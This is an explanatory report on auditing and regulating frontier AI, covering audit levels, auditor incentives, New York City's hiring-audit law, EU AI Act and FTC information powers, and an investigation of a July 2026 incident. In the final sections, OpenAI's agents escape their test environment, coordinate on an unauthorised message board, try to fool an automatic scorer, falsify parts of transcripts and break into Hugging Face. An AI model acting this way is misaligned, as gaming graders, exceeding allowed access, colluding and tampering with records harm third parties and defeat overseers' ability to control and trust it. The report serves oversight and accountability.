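| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
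| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the internal workings of key systems; samples of test logs; incident records; staff across the company | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised monitoring or hardware |
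| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A first-level auditor takes most of what the company says on trust and could easily miss the skipped biology test. A second-level auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and checks whether the company followed its release procedure, so the auditor would find the missing test if they sampled the right part of the log.

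Audits at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most evaluators had no better access than ordinary users, developers took part voluntarily, and nobody updated the findings when a system changed. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach the lowest level. They expected the second level to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and thought the third was possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

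The lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor. As the July attack suggests, an honest company can still hand over a false log if its own AI agents wrote it, and an auditor who trusts the company's good faith may accept it. The proposal places tamper-evident logging at its highest level, but it would make sense to require it much sooner for any record that an AI agent can edit.

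Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million second-level audit would cost the smallest company that the state laws treat as large about 0.2% of its annual revenue. The shortage of suitable auditors is a more serious problem, since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR and other organisations that test AI systems, and would benefit from a larger market for audits.

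### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to keep the client happy. The auditor can choose a slightly easier test, or interpret an ambiguous result in the client's favor, and still sincerely believe the conclusion. Financial auditing rules commonly treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that specializes in auditing frontier AI would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few developers to audit.

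Economists have tested what happens when auditors' incentives change. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and many of them hired and paid a private firm to do it. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Yet plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

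Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomised experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around.
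- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of measuring.
- Independent technical staff made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' work.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Among the plants that carried on as before, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The four changes made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the old system's main problem was not that it attracted dishonest people.

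About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group, which is roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to its funder, says that the researchers also doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

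### How much of this would work for AI

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and people now propose some of the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, such as certifying auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, much as the plants did before the experiment. Central payment would be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that pays auditors regardless of what they find. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to move away from direct payment before the market grows much further, and from their third level upwards, the money must come from someone other than the developer.

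Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many certified firms that could all take the same readings. There are only a few frontier developers, and an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for an expert on hacking. A regulator could still pick a team at random from a short list of qualified ones, which would at least stop the developer from choosing its own auditors.

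Back-checks, in which someone repeats part of an audit, work only if there is a right answer. An engineer can return to a chimney two weeks later and measure its dust emissions again. But if two auditors disagree about whether a developer's safety culture is adequate, neither has necessarily lied. Other parts of an AI audit can be repeated. A developer could keep an unchanged copy of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests.

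The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and cut off its water and electricity, and it penalised plants fairly often when it had evidence against them. A truthful report on an AI developer might lead to a small fine or no penalty. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors. They introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed, so a government that adopted only the cheapest one couldn't know how much of the effect to expect.

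### New York City's audit mandate

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote in the city. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

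Each audit centers on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that figure.

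*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also leaves much of the audit method open, including how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, which the law does not bind, so the employer's auditor often cannot see the data behind the tool or its inner workings.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers had done in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and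 the students could not see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied.

About 95% of employers had no posted audit, but this does not show that they broke the law. An employer might have used no automated tool, posted its report where nobody could find it, or decided that the law did not apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers say they give the score. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were required to have one.

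Some employers that posted no audit probably withheld it deliberately. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to publish a bad ratio, because anyone suing it for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence. The penalty for withholding the audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city may never discover the violation.

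More audits appeared later, and by November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116, but these covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection. Some companies also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many published results left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Depending on who those people were, a tool with an acceptable published ratio might have had a true ratio below 0.8.

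The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, mention one caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer.

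The city had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some involving the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so both reviews left out the much larger group that had posted nothing.

The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to do more than answer complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It would not study why so few people complained or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Relying on complaints is a poor answer because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved,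 let alone whether the law covered it.

A better mandate would require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement, even if only to say that it uses no such tool. Failing to file would then be a breach that officials could spot from a list. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, which would also stop old audits from disappearing. The state laws on frontier AI are less exposed to null compliance because their scope depends on computing power and revenue, which managers cannot change by describing their decisions differently.

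### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders have sometimes changed companies' behaviour without a mandate. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran a black-box test of commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's sex from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

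No law had forced them to do this. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that public naming had an effect beyond the general progress of the technology, but it can't prove this with only five companies, none of them chosen at random. The case was also unusually favourable to outsiders in ways that a skipped biology test is not: anyone could query the products, the result was a single embarrassing number, and the companies could fix the fault without giving up a product.

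Researchers who test a model without an invitation also take risks. A developer's terms of service may forbid questions that a safety test has to include, so the company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. Auditors under contract face a related danger if their report lowers the share price of a company far richer than they are. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test in good faith, report flaws responsibly and do not steal or misuse what they find. It would cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because losing access can end a research project even without a lawsuit.

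A safe harbour that was too broad would help criminals who claim to be researchers. It could also leave nobody liable for harm that a careless audit should have prevented. The proposal therefore makes protection conditional, and a researcher whose conduct was disputed would have to show that it met the conditions. Even without legislation, developers can publish rules for permitted testing and promise not to retaliate against people who follow them. But developers write those rules and can change them after an unwelcome finding, so a researcher planning a long project would be safer with a statute.

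## Powers to compel information and inspect models

A public authority can compel a developer to provide information, whereas a hired auditor has to negotiate over what it may see, and a researcher who tests a model uninvited can have their account closed. In the United States, an authority can order a company to hand over records and send people to testify. In the European Union, it can also demand access to the model itself. How much the authority learns depends on how precise its requests are and on the penalty for refusing them.

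### The sequence in the EU's AI Act

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to write, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

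Requests for information work better when they ask for specific records. If the AI Office asked the invented developer that skipped its biology test to describe its approach to biological risk, the company could answer in general terms without mentioning the skipped test. If the office instead asked for the date, model version and result of every biology test in the three months before the launch, the company would have to produce the records, admit that there are none, or give a false answer, which is itself punishable.

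Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can do this to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Commission's Scientific Panel of outside experts. The Office can investigate systemic risks without first exhausting its requests for information, so a developer of such a model can't delay an evaluation indefinitely by sending more documents.

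*Article 93* then lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request that the developer reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that a developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. EU competition law has long allowed a similar procedure.

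Under *Article 101*, a company that refuses to provide information, give access to a model or take a requested measure faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the maximum were lower for refusals, a company hiding a serious violation could reduce its potential fine by refusing to cooperate.

Stalling is also risky for a developer. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information or model access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces these rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. By the end of an extended period, however, a signatory of the Code of Practice may have lawfully deleted its records of serious incidents.

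### What "access to a model" includes

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface through which customers' software queries a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued for years about what that phrase covers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles most of the argument in advance. Its Article 2 lists the kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

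| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | See whether the model on sale gives dangerous answers |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that customers never see |
| Source code | Check whether filters and test software work as the company claims |
| Model weights | Retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability emerges |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running, and whether a test environment is really closed |
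| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Look for signs that the model recognises a test |

The list is not exhaustive. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can go further. Employee access is a good standard because officials don't have to know in advance what tools a developer has built. If the company's safety researchers can switch off a filter, the Commission can ask to do the same. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission probably couldn't demand the model's weights to check copyright paperwork.

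The decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds. These matter because a full set of tests can take hundreds of thousands of queries, and a company could formally comply but make the testing impossible by answering them slowly. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

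The regulation lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise learn from them which risks officials suspect. But companies also use access logs to detect theft, and if nobody records who accessed the weights during an evaluation, a theft in that period would be hard to trace. A sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep its own tamper-evident log and open it if something were stolen. It would need such a log anyway to defend its findings against a developer that disputed them.

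Articles 3 and 4 deal with the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to do the testing. It can find them through a public call, keep a standing list, use ordinary EU procurement, or appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a developer;
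- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- any contract with the developer under examination, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months.

None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts would have excluded many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned how by working for the developers. The regulation is unclear about whether past work for the Commission counts for or against an expert. Each expert must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and maintain security protocols for everything they see.

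The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto one. One ground for ending an appointment is an objection that "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria, which is a demanding test. Developers therefore can't choose a lenient examiner, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could before the experiment there.

### The first requests, August to October 2026

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives the exact date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement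 test over lab incidents* (2026) made public an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, about seven weeks after enforcement began.

Reports also differ on who received the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives that number only for separate questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal queries. Virkkunen did not name or count the recipients of the safety questions. They included some but not all developers of the "most advanced" models because, she explained, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers.

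In remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October and a speech in Dublin on 14 October, both quoted or summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen listed three subjects:

- Security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In August she had also mentioned the physical protection of infrastructure and the danger that people, or an AI, might steal a model.
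- External evaluation, meaning how much access developers give to outside testers and what they do with the testers' recommendations.
- Monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

The security questions address the central issue in the July incident, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment. Information on the second subject could also let people outside the companies compare, for the first time, how much access each developer gives its evaluators.

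Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests after judging the documents insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, which gives developers an argument for answering narrowly.

Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it must not mislead, and only a later, formal decision compels an answer. According to Euractiv, the Commission would similarly follow an unanswered letter with a second request, and could fine the company for ignoring that one. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such grace period, so the Commission seems to have chosen to offer it.

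Even a mild first letter from a regulator can change what companies do. Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but in his view platforms that had treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. He offers no measurements, and the Commission's platform team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. His argument is plausible mainly because a company that must answer a precise question first has to find the answer itself.

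### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

US authorities have older, more general powers. A subpoena orders someone to produce documents or testify. A civil investigative demand does much the same before anyone files a lawsuit, and can also require written answers. Various statutes give these powers to federal agencies, congressional committees and state attorneys general.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand only if a commissioner signs it. A company that receives one can ask the agency to cancel or narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC cannot punish it directly and must ask a federal court to order compliance. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order, and it can then face fines that grow until it complies.

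Courts usually side with the agency. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court wrote that an agency doesn't need evidence of a violation and may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being violated. A company that fights a reasonable demand will probably lose, but it may delay compliance by months, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

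The authority requirement has more effect on AI cases. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, and no statute gives it a general power to inspect AI systems for safety. It could demand the invented developer's biology test log because the company told the public that it tests every model, and a missing test might make that statement deceptive. If the company had said nothing about testing, the FTC would have to argue that releasing the model untested was unfair to consumers, which is a harder case to make.

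The FTC used these powers against AI developers in 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Testimony has an advantage over documents because officials can follow up on a vague answer while the witness is still under oath.

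Both tools are better suited to obtaining records and testimony than to inspecting a working model. An agency could demand a copy of the weights as electronic records, but they are of little use without the computers, software and staff to run them. Unlike the EU regulation, the FTC's powers do not explicitly allow officials to use the developer's own systems with an employee's access permissions.

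### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

California's attorney general can issue subpoenas during an investigation, before deciding whether to sue. If a company refuses to comply, the state can ask a superior court to order it to. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face and sued the company in November 2026 over its safeguards and its statements about them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected security incidents in general terms. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of, and of thwarting the investigation.

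The state alleges this "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a party has yet to prove. Redactions can be lawful, since a message about a break-in may contain legal advice, a customer's secrets or an unfixed flaw. A judge deciding whether OpenAI obstructed the state would need to compare the wording of the subpoenas with what the company withheld and the reasons it gave.

One allegation suggests that the inquiry produced new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knew of only a handful of incidents, and California's incident reporting law had not brought the larger number to light. The number alone is hard to interpret, because it might include dozens of trivial cases in which an agent opened a web page it should not have, or several attacks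 as serious as the one on Hugging Face. To judge how serious the incidents were, the state would need to know the date of each one, the model involved, what the agent reached and how long it took someone to notice.

Suing gave the state another way to get these details, because a plaintiff can demand evidence through discovery under a judge's supervision. Discovery is slower than an honest answer to a subpoena, and the state had to commit to a case before it had seen most of the evidence.

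### What a company can still withhold

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it would expose trade secrets. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act's confidentiality rules favour companies, because regulators must meet a high and undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often block access just by claiming that something is secret.

This argument seems too pessimistic about the AI Office. The confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code once they have obtained them. Article 91 contains no exception that would let a developer withhold such material. Under the 2026 regulation, once formal proceedings are open, the Commission can also require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and may treat the material as non-confidential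 if the company doesn't. The argument is stronger for national authorities, which can get source code only under specific conditions, as the summary of *Article 74* explains.

Secrecy also complicates cases where the evidence belongs to a third party. Suppose Hugging Face gave the Commission its server logs for a case against OpenAI. OpenAI would have a right to see the evidence, but the logs might expose weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. Under the regulation, the Commission would normally show the full logs only to a few outside lawyers and technical experts working for OpenAI, who would be barred from sharing the contents with the company.

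Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. If the invented developer's lawyers commissioned a report on why the biology test never happened, US authorities probably could not obtain it. They could still demand the test log and question the engineer, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The FTC also requires companies to list the documents they withhold as privileged, so officials can at least see how much is missing. Privilege is narrower in European Commission competition cases, where the EU's highest court has refused to extend it to communications with in-house lawyers. The same limit would probably apply under the AI Act.

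The EU also has difficulty because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The Act obliges developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, whom the Commission can ask for information. But the records and engineers stay abroad, and Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials search a developer's offices. The Commission does have that power in other fields, and in December 2025 it carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland during an inquiry into foreign subsidies to the online marketplace Temu. Even so, its preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests about its EU operations, IT systems and business records, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The Commission's main leverage over an AI developer is its power to order a model withdrawn from the European market. A company with millions of European customers has a strong reason to avoid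 that, but the threat is weak against one that has few, or that used the model only in its own laboratory.

The risk that someone steals the model weights is a better reason to be careful about giving officials access than to refuse it, because officials don't need their own copy. The regulation lets them work on the developer's infrastructure, where the company's defences still protect the weights. If those defences are too weak for a supervised visit by a few examiners, that weakness is a bigger security problem than the visit.

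### Who reads the answers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's written answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The staffing is respectable for a new regulator, and cybersecurity is the right expertise for the July attack. It is less useful for evaluating a biology test, which requires knowing whether the questions resembled real steps in making a weapon.

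The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission, and most work in academia. One is Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing proposal discussed earlier. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. But the members have other jobs, so they can't replace officials who follow one developer's releases from week to week.

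Christoph judged the Office significantly under-resourced in May 2026, before the requests went out. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, although other units share some of the work. The Office's workload is also growing, because the July amendments to the Act extended its remit beyond general-purpose models to include AI within the largest online platforms.

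A shortage of staff to read developers' answers affects which questions are worth asking. Thirty companies can easily send long descriptions of their security policies, and 40 people could spend months reading them without learning whether anyone followed the policies. The Office would probably learn more by asking a few developers for a small, random sample of raw test logs and having two specialists check each log against the model it describes.

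## Investigating an incident after the fact

Anyone investigating an AI incident depends on records that other people made, kept and agreed to hand over. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left many records, most of them on OpenAI's computers. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading them, then published their findings with a long list of reasons for caution.

### What happened, and who noticed first

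OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, which act on their own over many steps, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found one another on an unauthorised message board, and eventually broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

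The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in a hacking test; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline, and hacking tests resume on 7 July |
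| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19–20 July | An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems leads the company to the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

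Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident on 20 July, when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced this together from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August.

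OpenAI disclosed the details in stages. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and did not mention any earlier warnings. Three days later it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). An update on 28 July added that the research model was never meant for release and that agents had also used four accounts on other services. The conference talk traced the message boards back to May. OpenAI did not acknowledge until 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May.

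OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions, and this account influenced officials. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts in other states wrote to the company that its agent had intended "to steal an answer key". Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two motives call for different remedies, because better protection of the answers would do little to stop an agent from trying to deceive whoever is marking its work.

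### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them under contract, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six concerned the attack: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

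The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. It therefore excluded both the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. It also excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
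- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies would work.

These exclusions affected what outsiders could say about the cause. The researchers could and did report that the test had contributed. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which drives agents to look for cheats. Only OpenAI could examine whether its training had also contributed. It found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. No outsider checked that analysis, or OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

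The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data, which brought the total to six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers who can't see the missing material at least have the researchers' word on whether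 it mattered.

### Gaps in the records

The evidence consisted of a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy held about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

OpenAI selected the material. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. This kind of sample over-represents agents that attacked and can miss those that read the board and left. After the researchers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had touched the main board. That search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

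The researchers then checked the transcripts against the board by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 is large enough to support this, because if 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, the chance of picking none of those messages would be about 0.6% (0.95^100). However, both sources came from OpenAI. The researchers could ask for more data, and got it several times, but could not search the company's systems themselves.

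Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a computer had reset and wiped its recent history. Others seemed to stop early. Allowing for these gaps, the researchers estimated they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, though apparently not much. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the researchers found was an obvious small test, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications.

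Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because a day earlier they had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, because they saw no successful deletions in the transcripts and little reason for agents to delete anything. But the transcripts ended on 13 July, so they don't cover the last week, when tampering would have been easiest.

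The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. They gave only an approximate start and end, and OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The researchers estimated them with their own method, which they checked against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are probably good enough to show on which afternoon hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face. An official who wanted to know whether a member of staff could have stopped the attack after a particular alert would need exact recorded times rather than estimates by the agents or investigators.

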